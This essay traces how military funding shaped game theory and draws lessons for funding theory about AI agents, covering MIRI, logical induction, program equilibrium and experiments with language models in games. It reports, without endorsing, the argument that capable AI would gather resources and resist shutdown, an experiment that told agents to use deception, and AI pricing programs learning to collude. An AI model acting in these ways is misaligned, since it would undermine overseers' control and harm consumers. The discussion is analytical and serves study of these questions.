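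For example, suppose a planner wants to know whether an ally that has promised to open its airfields in a war will do so. To use Nash's method, he has to write down what the ally would gain from keeping its promise, what it would suffer for breaking it, and what it believes about everyone else. But if he knew all that, he would already know most of what he had hoped to learn. The theory of two-person zero-sum games requires much less information, and it gives a definite answer for a duel between a fighter and a bomber.

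Equilibrium, the part of the theory that eventually became dominant, was not the part the patrons most wanted. They may still have influenced it, since RAND paid Nash to keep working on two-person cooperative games. But they funded equilibrium as one item among many, and when they lost interest in game theory, they had no special reason to regret that one.

### Instructions, fear and self-interest

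The claim that military patronage shaped game theory's concepts is the most interesting of the three, and the easiest to make without enough evidence. A theory can suit a patron who had no influence on its content, so showing influence requires showing that the concepts would have been different without the patronage.

The idea behind Amadae's point about instructions, that a player can choose a complete plan in advance, goes back to Émile Borel in 1921 and von Neumann in 1928. They were thinking about games such as poker, and neither had an American military contract. So the idea did not come from the Cold War, though the Cold War may explain why planners found it attractive.

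Game theory is also less mechanical than she suggests. She says that its rules ideally specify a single outcome, or a randomised one, regardless of who carries them out. That describes the minimax theorem quite well, but many games have several Nash equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a road, for example, cannot calculate from their payoffs which side to keep to, so they need to know the local custom. Economists have used the theory most in games with several equilibria, where it gives players less definite instructions.

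Other critics focus on fear. In a polemical blog post, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Pilkington (2012) says that Nash assumed a paranoid world without trust, and reports that Mirowski connects Nash's solution concept with a "paranoid style" of thinking. Pilkington also quotes the economist Yanis Varoufakis and his co-authors, who call Nash's solution to the bargaining problem an "equilibrium of fear".

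This is partly right, because in Nash's game of simultaneous demands each player holds back for fear of getting nothing. But Nash had already derived his bargaining formula, without any appeal to fear, from conditions that a fair-minded arbitrator might accept. Fear is not part of the definition of equilibrium either, and the two drivers are in equilibrium while trusting each other with their lives.

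The remaining assumption is self-interest. Nash's players each maximise their own payoff, which can include concern for others, but most applications assume that it doesn't. A critic could say that assuming self-interest came naturally to people who spent their days thinking about the Soviet Union. One can check whether the Cold War was responsible by looking at people who made the same assumption without its influence.

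### Vienna, Cournot and Chicago

The historian Robert Leonard traces game theory to Europe between the wars, particularly to discussions of chess and the psychology of its players. According to Weintraub, Leonard sees von Neumann's theory of coalitions as an attempt to understand the conflicts between individuals and groups that von Neumann believed had led to the collapse of European civilisation.

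Erickson adds a source in Viennese economics, where economists had long argued about how to divide a product's value among whatever went into making it. If a weaver and a loom together produce cloth worth 10, and neither can produce anything alone, it is unclear how much of the 10 each contributed. Two players who can only win a prize together face the same question.

This history is good evidence that RAND did not invent game theory. It is less helpful on the origins of Nash equilibrium, the concept that economists adopted. Nash worked it out in postwar America with government money, and he broke with the theory of coalitions that Leonard traces to Europe.

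For equilibrium, the obvious comparison is Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competing producers, but it came to be seen as a precursor to Nash's work partly through later reinterpretation. Giocoli describes how Martin Shubik denied more than once that Nash equilibrium was relevant to economics, then made it the foundation of his 1959 book *Strategy and Market Structure*. Shubik thought economists would find the concept less strange if it had a respectable history, so he presented Cournot's solution as a state that neither producer wants to leave. Most economists had read it as the end of a series of adjustments.

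Cournot's work is therefore poor evidence that economists would soon have arrived at Nash's general concept by themselves, since they had already had more than a century to do it. It is much better evidence that the assumption of self-interest didn't depend on the nuclear arms race, because Cournot had assumed long before then that each firm looks after its own profit.

The Chicago school of economists, such as Milton Friedman, provides a more recent comparison. Foka-Kavalieraki contrasts its funding, which came from small foundations and businessmen who favoured free markets, with the government funding behind the mathematical theory of rational choice at Princeton and RAND. She thinks funding helped to form both schools, affecting their research agendas, their methods and their relations with other sciences, especially psychology. But both explained behaviour by what individuals gain from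 it, so military money can't have been necessary for that assumption. Foka-Kavalieraki complains that Amadae's 2003 history of rational choice does not discuss Friedman at all.

Foka-Kavalieraki overstates the separation between the two traditions. She writes that they had no connection, but also reports that Friedman often went to seminars at the Cowles Commission, which was housed at the University of Chicago until 1955 and had contracts with RAND. The schools also differed in many ways besides funding, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to money.

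Her account of politics at Cowles does complicate Amadae's story. Amadae presents rational choice theory as a defence of capitalist democracy against collectivism, but the economists at Cowles, taken as a group, stood somewhere between John Maynard Keynes and the socialist Oskar Lange. Many of them wanted better tools for managing an economy, which made them an unlikely choice if the armed forces were paying for a defence of free markets.

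### Biologists, Russians and a borrowed multiplier

Biology is the best test of whether military patronage shaped game theory, because John Maynard Smith arrived at a form of Nash equilibrium without having heard of Nash. The animals in his models do not reason, distrust one another or follow orders.

Biology did have some connection to the Cold War, however. According to Weintraub, biologists came across game theory in several places, most notably in research on resolving conflicts, which had grown up around the arms race. Even the words "hawk" and "dove" were familiar from arguments about the Vietnam War. So the biologists probably owed the general idea of a game to a literature that military money had helped to create, though they did not get the equilibrium from it.

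The Soviet, Israeli and German groups are weaker evidence, because none of them was independent of the American work. Nikolai Vorob'ev, who led the subject in Leningrad, knew that work and edited Russian translations of it. Still, he published a method for listing the equilibria of two-player games in 1958, six years before Lemke and Howson's more practical algorithm. This shows that a mathematician could use equilibrium in a country that officially rejected both capitalism and American strategy. Aumann in Jerusalem and Reinhard Selten in Germany both worked on the American arms control contract, but Selten's first improvement to Nash equilibrium came from a paper about firms.

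Economics could also influence strategy. Amadae says that Thomas Schelling relied on the prisoner's dilemma to defend mutual deterrence. Schelling's 1958 paper on surprise attack does begin with a game, but halfway through he replaces it with another kind of model, which he had learned as a young economist studying national income.

Suppose a false alarm makes one country 8 percentage points more likely to attack, and each country responds to any rise in the other's likelihood of attacking with a rise half as large. The second country becomes 4 points more likely to attack, which adds 2 points to the first, then 1 to the second, and so on, until the totals settle at about 11 and 5 points. If each response were larger than the change that prompted it, the increases would keep growing. Strategists came to call the first case stable, and made stability a central aim of nuclear policy. The idea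 came from Keynes's theory of unemployment, where the multiplier follows the same arithmetic because one person's spending becomes another's income and part of it is spent again.

### Did the theory have a fixed content?

Erickson thinks the question assumes too much. He describes game theory, like the 1944 book, as a collection of pieces that "hang together not because of their internal structure" but because of accidents of history. Military mathematicians took from it a theory of optimisation, peace researchers a way to study cooperation, and biologists a theory of evolution. In a review of Erickson's book for the British Society for Literature and Science, Jon Adams concluded that one discipline after another had been disappointed by game theory, and that it survived because there was always another to take it up. He notes that some people now prefer to speak of "game theories".

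If this is right, the armed forces could not have permanently fixed their assumptions in the theory, because its users kept changing it. But it also suggests that a patron who could not change any part of the theory could still make some parts grow faster than others by funding the people who favored them. The patrons chose the researchers, who then chose the solution concepts, a choice that Shubik told Erickson is almost "an act of projection of self onto society".

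Erickson probably overstates the theory's lack of content. The minimax theorem has meant the same thing since 1928, and the definition of Nash equilibrium has hardly changed since 1950. The number of people using each of them changed, and so did what they used them for.

### The same argument about physics

Historians of physics had a similar dispute. In "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), Paul Forman argued that military money had turned American physicists away from understanding nature and towards techniques and devices, though they still believed they were free. For example, Charles Townes built the maser, a forerunner of the laser, at Columbia University with support from the armed services, which wanted shorter radio waves. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that physics has no true course from which money could divert it, because physics is whatever physicists do, and that they did a great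 deal of important physics in those years.

Kevles's objection applies to game theory too, since nobody knows what it would have become with other patrons. But historians of game theory have slightly more evidence, because Cournot and Maynard Smith both worked on equilibrium without military patronage. Game theory was also cheap. A physicist who lost a contract might lose his laboratory, but a mathematician who lost one could continue in any job that left him time to think. Military money therefore probably had less influence on game theory than on microwave experiments.

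### A verdict on each claim

Military money greatly increased the amount of research on game theory in the fifteen years or so after the war. Probably no one else would have paid for work on that scale before the Ford Foundation arrived. Economists might eventually have adopted the theory without military money, but they would probably have had fewer people to learn it from.

Military funding also influenced which problems people studied, strongly at RAND and less at Princeton. Most of those problems little interested the economists of the 1980s, who cared about auctions and regulated monopolies. The main exception was hidden information in repeated games.

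There is only weak evidence that military patrons determined what game theory's concepts assume about people. The ideas of a strategy as a complete plan and of a self-interested player both predate the Cold War, and biologists later applied equilibrium to animals. A document showing that a patron rejected one solution concept in favour of another, and that the researchers complied, would be a good reason to reconsider. RAND's treatment of Coase shows that it could interfere in this way when it felt its interests were at stake.

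## Who pays for theory about AI agents today, and what has it produced?

Charitable foundations paid for much of the early theory about AI agents, and the British government has since put in larger sums. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, ran the best-known programme. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main work. Researchers in agent foundations want a mathematical theory of what goal-directed agents are and how very capable ones would reason and behave, which they hope will help people build advanced AI safely.

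### A funder with doubts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year.

MIRI had chosen five recent results for evaluation. Eight outside academics and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed the four that had been written up, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. They found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one clear exception. They judged the total output to be about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open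 Philanthropy therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed even if it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about the work. He may have understood it better than the others, but he had also collaborated with MIRI.

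No outside academic saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up. That result was largely responsible for a much bigger grant a year later. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the foundation sceptical, but it thought there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, and it recommended $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years, and in April 2020 it awarded MIRI another $7.7 million, also over two years.

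### Logical induction

Probability theory usually assumes that people know all the logical consequences of what they believe. But someone can know how to calculate π without knowing whether a particular distant digit is a 7. In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a standard for reasonable beliefs about such questions and an algorithm that meets it.

They imagined the reasoner as a market. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for contracts on mathematical statements. A contract pays $1 if its statement is true, so the price is the probability the reasoner gives that statement. A separate program slowly proves theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader who follows a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

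Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing contracts at 30 cents when each pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell one, wait for someone to compute the digit, and then sell another. If 7 comes up one time in ten, she takes in 30 cents per contract and pays out 10 cents on average. By staking a small part of her money each time, she could make unlimited profits without ever going into debt. A reasoner that meets the standard can't allow a trader to do this, so its prices must approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a better pattern in the digits.

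Garrabrant and his colleagues derived many guarantees from this one condition. The reasoner's probabilities converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can generate a series of provable statements, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities when they appear, even if their proofs take far longer to find.

The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation. Every day it combines a growing list of possible traders and searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. A fixed-point theorem, like the one in Nash's proof, shows that such prices exist, but the algorithm has to find them by brute force, and each additional open question can double the number of cases it must check. The algorithm's guarantees also concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be. Logical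 induction shows that a reasoner can meet the standard in principle, but engineers can't use the algorithm as it stands.

### The team leaves MIRI

MIRI had shifted its main effort away from agent foundations by the time most of Open Philanthropy's money arrived. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the institute turned to more engineering-heavy safety research in 2017, and its leaders concluded in 2020 that this had largely failed. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

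The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected significant results in time. This was mainly a judgement about how fast AI was advancing. Someone who expects slower progress could accept the same mathematics and continue to fund it. In August a former member wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. By June 2026 MIRI was publishing StopWatch, a daily commentary on AI news, which MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presents as a way to help people start good conversations about AI.

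An employee commenting on the institute's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. He was giving a personal opinion while his employer was asking for money. Ideas can also be common in discussions without being used to build or test a system.

### Game theory for programs

A group at Carnegie Mellon University starts from ordinary game theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from another philanthropic body, helped start the group's laboratory. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out the group's research agenda and argues that making each AI system share our goals may not be enough.

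In their example, two AI agents provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part and earns the quality of the whole service, plus 4 if its part is worse, or plus 2 if the two are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. On a scale up to 7,000, a bonus of 4 would hardly matter compared with the quality of the service, but the agents would still end up at 0.

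AI agents might escape such traps in a way that people can't, by reading each other's source code. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each program can read the other before it chooses. Alice and Bob each get 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its owner gets 4 and the other owner gets 0.

Alice and Bob could both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Each then gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium, called a program equilibrium. Versions of the idea go back to the 1980s. The players can cooperate without repeating the game or having a court enforce an agreement.

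This equilibrium is fragile, because if Bob's program contains one extra space, both programs defect. Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019. It cooperates with probability 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at every level and on average stops after about 100. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players' programs cooperate.

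Submitting a program that defects lowers a player's expected payoff. If Alice's program cooperates with probability c, Bob's cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99c. Alice's expected payoff is then 1.03 + 1.97c, which rises from 1.03 if she always defects to 3 if she always cooperates. The two programs also need not be identical, since they would still always cooperate with each other if one of them cooperated outright 2 per cent of the time instead of 1.

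Program equilibrium does not ensure cooperation, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. It also requires a guarantee that the code each program reads is the code that will run. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that the theory assumes Alice and Bob are rational enough to choose good programs, and that it doesn't explain how an AI system could learn to behave this way by itself. They cite experiments on whether learning systems cooperate with near-copies of themselves, but call this work preliminary.

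### British public money

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme aims to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within specified limits. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. The project's research agenda includes game theory, learning theory and computational complexity. Both programmes are larger than Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020, which came to about $15 million (roughly £11 million), but they also pay for work that is much closer to engineering.

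### Mathematics, science or neither?

Small independent groups such as Dovetail, where Alex Altair works, are at the other end of the scale. In *Agent foundations*, a post that prompted a long argument, Altair (2025) wrote that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and that he finds it hard to think how experiments would be relevant.

He gave several reasons. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He did not think existing AI models displayed the phenomenon he wanted to understand. He also believed he had seen enough of agents in ordinary life but lacked an understanding of them. He drew a comparison with the theory of computation, which he thought people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out without knowing anything about transistors.

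An anonymous critic who does not work in AI safety replied to the post that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. The critic added that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Humans and current AI models are at least partly agents, so the critic saw little reason to trust a theory about future systems if it explains nothing about either.

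Another commenter, aysja, pointed out that thinking from first principles had produced relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that the successful theories became reliable because scientists later tested and corrected them.

Altair had also claimed that Alan Turing worked out computability to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair admitted he was not confident in the claim. His main point still holds, since Turing developed the theory without experiments. But the correction makes Turing a poor example of someone who set out to meet a practical need with pure theory and succeeded.

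Altair's replies narrowed the disagreement. He said he had worked on the problem for a little over three years and expected to need a few more. He had nothing to test yet because his theory did not make strong claims, but once it did, he would look for ways to apply it. He also wanted it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which is hard to reconcile with the post's claim that experiments on existing models would not help him. Nobody in the discussion offered a rule for deciding how long a theorist can reasonably go without a test.

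One commenter, Cole Wyeth, had predicted from a theory of ideal prediction that language models would do reasonably well on an abstract task without special training, and an experiment seemed to confirm it. He called the connection "very loose", but the example shows that this kind of theory can sometimes guide an experiment on current models.

### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

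The critic also asked Altair what "coherence arguments" prove, which have long been part of the case for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Their premise is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own standards than another available plan. The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable AI would avoid such mistakes and so would maximise expected utility. Many people who accept this also expect such an AI to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

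The expected-utility theorem of 1947 shows that anyone who satisfies certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. One of the axioms is that an agent can compare any two options. The theorem doesn't show that people who violate the axioms lose anything, so it doesn't establish the starting claim.

Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and cannot rank them. Another £100 a year in either city would not settle the matter, so she is not indifferent between them. She gives up the Lisbon offer for the Oslo one, then gives up Oslo for the Lisbon job at £100 less a year. Neither exchange went against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse version of the offer she started with.

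She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the original Lisbon job, she refuses the worse one and stays with Oslo. This rule never requires her to act against her preferences or to rank the two cities. An agent can therefore protect itself from this trick without satisfying the axiom.

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that leaving options unranked has other disadvantages. For example, an AI that manages two hospitals might refuse to weigh a loss at one against a gain at the other. A coin toss will decide which exchange it can make tomorrow. Heads takes one bed from the north hospital and gives the south three, and tails does the reverse. Nothing changes if the AI refuses both exchanges, but if it commits today to accepting whichever comes up, each hospital gains one bed on average. It then behaves as if it had a rate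 for trading one hospital's beds against the other's, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

This is a good reason to expect capable agents to eventually rank some of the options they initially leave unranked. It does not show that they must rank all of them, and designers might want some to stay unranked. An AI that was indifferent between shutting down and carrying on would resist shutdown for a trivial gain, but an AI that could not rank the two would not necessarily do so.

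## Which lessons carry over to theory about AI agents?

Game theory is an obvious precedent for funding abstract work on AI agents. It had few users for decades and lost the interest of its main patron, but it still became a standard method. In online arguments about whether a capable AI must maximise expected utility, defenders of the 1947 axioms have pointed out that game theory and much of microeconomics rest on them. Sceptics have answered that classical game theory often mispredicts what people do, and that researchers then write papers about whatever the theory left out. Both sides have a point, since the results of RAND's first experiment went against equilibrium, but economists later found equilibrium very useful.

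Any lesson from a single history is an inference, and it carries over only if the conditions behind it still hold.

### Money bought people and time

The military paid many of the people who worked on games around 1950, but its funding did not lead economists to adopt the theory. They did so some thirty years later, for reasons of their own. The funding had a lasting effect because some of the people it supported found permanent university posts. Robert Aumann, for example, was still training students in Jerusalem after the arms control contract ended.

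Theorists of AI agents are mostly in a weaker position. More than a month after the agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, at least one member was still looking for funding. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld's group is better placed because it belongs to a university.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $15 million between 2016 and 2020. If a university invested that sum and earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, it could spend $600,000 a year indefinitely, perhaps enough for three researchers. The history of game theory supports such an arrangement, but only for a funder who thinks the field has decades to develop. A funder who expects extremely powerful AI by 2030 should spend the money now. In either case, papers and conferences are a poor measure of acceptance, because a grant can pay for them.

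### Rivals to the leading approach

Von Neumann preferred the theory of coalitions to Nash equilibrium, the concept that economists eventually adopted. Nash did not need von Neumann's approval, because Princeton's mathematics department let students work on almost anything and an agency with no programme in game theory funded him.

A young theorist of AI agents has more possible patrons than in 2016, now that the British government and the Cooperative AI Foundation both fund research. But the field is still so small that a few people's opinions matter a lot. For example, MIRI's team left largely because the two people who had set it up no longer expected significant results in time.

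Funders can support rival ideas. Much of the theory starts from an agent that maximises expected utility. One alternative starts from the fact that thinking takes effort. In a common version, the agent has a default probability of choosing each option, which is how it would behave without thinking. It then chooses each option with a probability proportional to the default probability times e^(βu), where u is the option's utility and β is higher when thinking takes less effort. If there are two options with equal default probabilities, and the utility of one is 1 higher than that of the other, the agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser is the limiting case in which thinking takes no effort. Nobody knows yet which starting point will be more useful for AI, so there is a case for funding both.

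Von Neumann misjudged at least one important idea, so a funder should not let the most respected person in a field decide alone what gets money. His misjudgment doesn't mean that founders are usually wrong. He also gave the field the minimax theorem and, with Morgenstern, measurable utility, and both are still in use.

### Failed tests and long survival

Armen Alchian and John Williams did not play the equilibrium in RAND's hundred-round game, yet the concept of equilibrium became useful. This may encourage theorists whose ideas fail their first test, but the comparison helps only if their theory also made a definite prediction. Nash's theory did, so later researchers could look for the assumption that had failed and replace it, for example by letting some players care about more than money.

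Much of agent foundations has not reached that stage, and Alex Altair concedes that his own theory hasn't. Some critics compare the field to string theory because both study things that nobody can currently experiment on. Altair hopes to make predictions about current systems eventually, so the comparison may prove unfair to him.

A research programme's survival is also poor evidence of its value. Mathematicians kept working on stable sets for decades after 1944, partly because nobody knew whether every game had one, and economists made little use of the results. A funder could give less weight to a programme's age and ask whether each revision of the theory predicts something new before anyone runs the next experiment.

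### A sibling subject

Linear programming attracted oil companies within about five years. It shared its mathematics with the theory of zero-sum games, and several researchers worked on both. The Navy's project at Princeton covered both subjects, so money for one also supported people who worked on the other. But linear programming also drew attention away from game theory.

In AI safety, quick practical returns come from engineering work on existing models, which has much less in common with agent foundations. People can be very good at testing language models without knowing the theory, so a grant for testing does little to keep theorists employed. Engineering can still displace theory, as it did at MIRI in 2017. A funder who wants both would probably have to set money aside for theory.

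The study of programs that read one another's code is an exception, because the same student can prove a theorem about such programs and then have language models write them.

### Problems from outside the field

Economists adopted game theory once they wanted to study auctions, regulation and bargaining, and could model these problems as games. Theory about AI agents would need a similar group of outsiders with problems it can model.

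For the game theory of AI agents, such a group probably exists. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and automated traders played a major part. They also mention pricing software, where a regulator wants to stop competing firms' programs from learning to cooperate to keep prices high.

In one of their examples, two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both pay for their own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to work on global warming, each gets 40,000. But if one pays for its streets while the other gives to global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two funds used open-source AI systems to decide, each could make its gift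 depend on the other's code.

It is harder to name outsiders who need to know what an agent is, which is the central question of agent foundations. The obvious candidates are AI companies, but they can't run logical induction, and they have trained very capable systems without a theory of agency. So the condition that outsiders need the answers mostly fails for agent foundations, though it holds for another part of the field.

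### Thirty years against the forecasts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Game Theory* says the theory has been secure as an analytical tool since at least the late 1970s, some thirty years after the 1944 book. If a theory of AI agents began today and took as long, it would be accepted in about 2056.

Some forecasters expect that to be far too late. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It compared actual progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario its members had published earlier, and found that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, the milestone would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody slows development down. The group has also revised its dates a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo,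 Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Demis Hassabis expects it in two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He runs Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, and has acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments to take notice. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

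The slowest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The report's demanding definition of AGI requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

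If the theory takes thirty years to win acceptance, AGI is about as likely as not to arrive first, even on the slow forecast. That forecast gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI ever arrives and, if it does, an even chance that it arrives by 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent. Interpolating between the published dates gives nearly 50 per cent by 2056, when the thirty years would end.

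Forecasts of this kind have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that experts, superforecasters and he himself had mostly expected less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar error on three earlier benchmarks. But Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and national income so far.

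The delay could be shorter this time. Game theorists spent much of those thirty years developing tools for private information and empty threats, and then a whole profession had to learn them. A theory about AI agents might only have to convince the engineers at a few companies. Firms that could see linear programming save money adopted it quickly, without waiting for most economists to do so.

### Language models as players

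RAND's mathematicians first tested equilibrium predictions on two colleagues six years after the book came out. Theorists can now quickly run thousands of games with working AI agents.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. Affonso used neutral letters for the two choices and told the models in the prompt that there would be ten rounds.

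The models played many competitive games similarly and close to what theory predicts. For example, they bid roughly their true values in Vickrey's auction. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 per cent for people who play once.

A player who cares only about points should always defect in the last round, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, much as Alchian and Williams cooperated for a long stretch and defected at the end. Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation for its own sake but grants that it may not have applied backward induction, and Flood and Dresher could not tell such explanations apart either.

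The raw cooperation rates are not fully comparable, because the larger models played only against fixed programs, once for each combination, while the smaller ones also played one another. A model that returns favours will cooperate more if it meets more cooperative partners. (The trial counts for the two groups also add up to more than the stated total.) But the difference in rates is too large for the mix of partners to explain. After a partner had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent.

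Two smaller projects also found a lot of cooperation. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models. When partners changed from round to round, several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language models in Cournot's market tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium when the prompt described several rounds. For firms, cooperating here means producing less and charging more. The result depended on the prompt and the model.

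The AI models in these experiments get replaced, a problem Flood and Dresher did not have with their human subjects. OpenAI's small models went from cooperating half the time with GPT-4o Mini to almost never with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent. A theory that fits this year's models may fail on next year's. Game theory takes a player's payoffs as given, but a useful theory of AI agents may have to explain how training produces them.

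Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) came closer to testing an idea that began as pure theory. In one test, language models read the source code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time.

Then they had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code and played ten rounds per match. After each match, the agents saw their opponent's program and wrote a new one, for ten matches in all. Their instructions were either to maximise their score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. The programs made the most use of the opponent's code in the first match. After that, the agents mostly settled on simple programs that reciprocated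 cooperation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kind of agent would spread if higher-scoring agents became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain score-maximisers took over.

This shows that language models can write and understand such programs, but it is only weak evidence for program equilibrium. The theory is interesting mainly because it allows cooperation in a game played once, but these agents played ten rounds and could reward and punish each other. A population that is stable against two other kinds of agent could also lose to a program nobody tried.

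### When proofs are cheap

AI may also change how theorists get their proofs. OpenAI claims that one of its models has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with hundreds of other open problems. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the Navier–Stokes result and that doing so could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

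If the claims are even partly right, proof may stop being the scarce part of theoretical work, though in game theory it was not always scarce. Nash's existence proof was short, and his definition of equilibrium mattered more. William Lucas's game with no stable set took 24 years to find. A machine might have found it much sooner, but economists probably still would not have wanted stable sets.

A machine can quickly prove what different decision theories recommend in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI system, but the proofs do not settle which theory the agents should be built to follow. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The agents make the same choice with probability m. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. It expects 3m from cooperating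 and m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m from defecting, so it should cooperate if m is above ⅔. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its choice causes, so it should defect, because that gains 1 point whatever the other does.

AI systems may learn to make such choices too. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, meaning the ability to judge which research is worth doing. But those tasks had answers that somebody could check, and with Nash equilibrium the check took about thirty years. For now, a funder might do well to pay for people who compare definitions and try them on real problems, and spend less on those who extend a definition nobody has used.

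### One success among many theories

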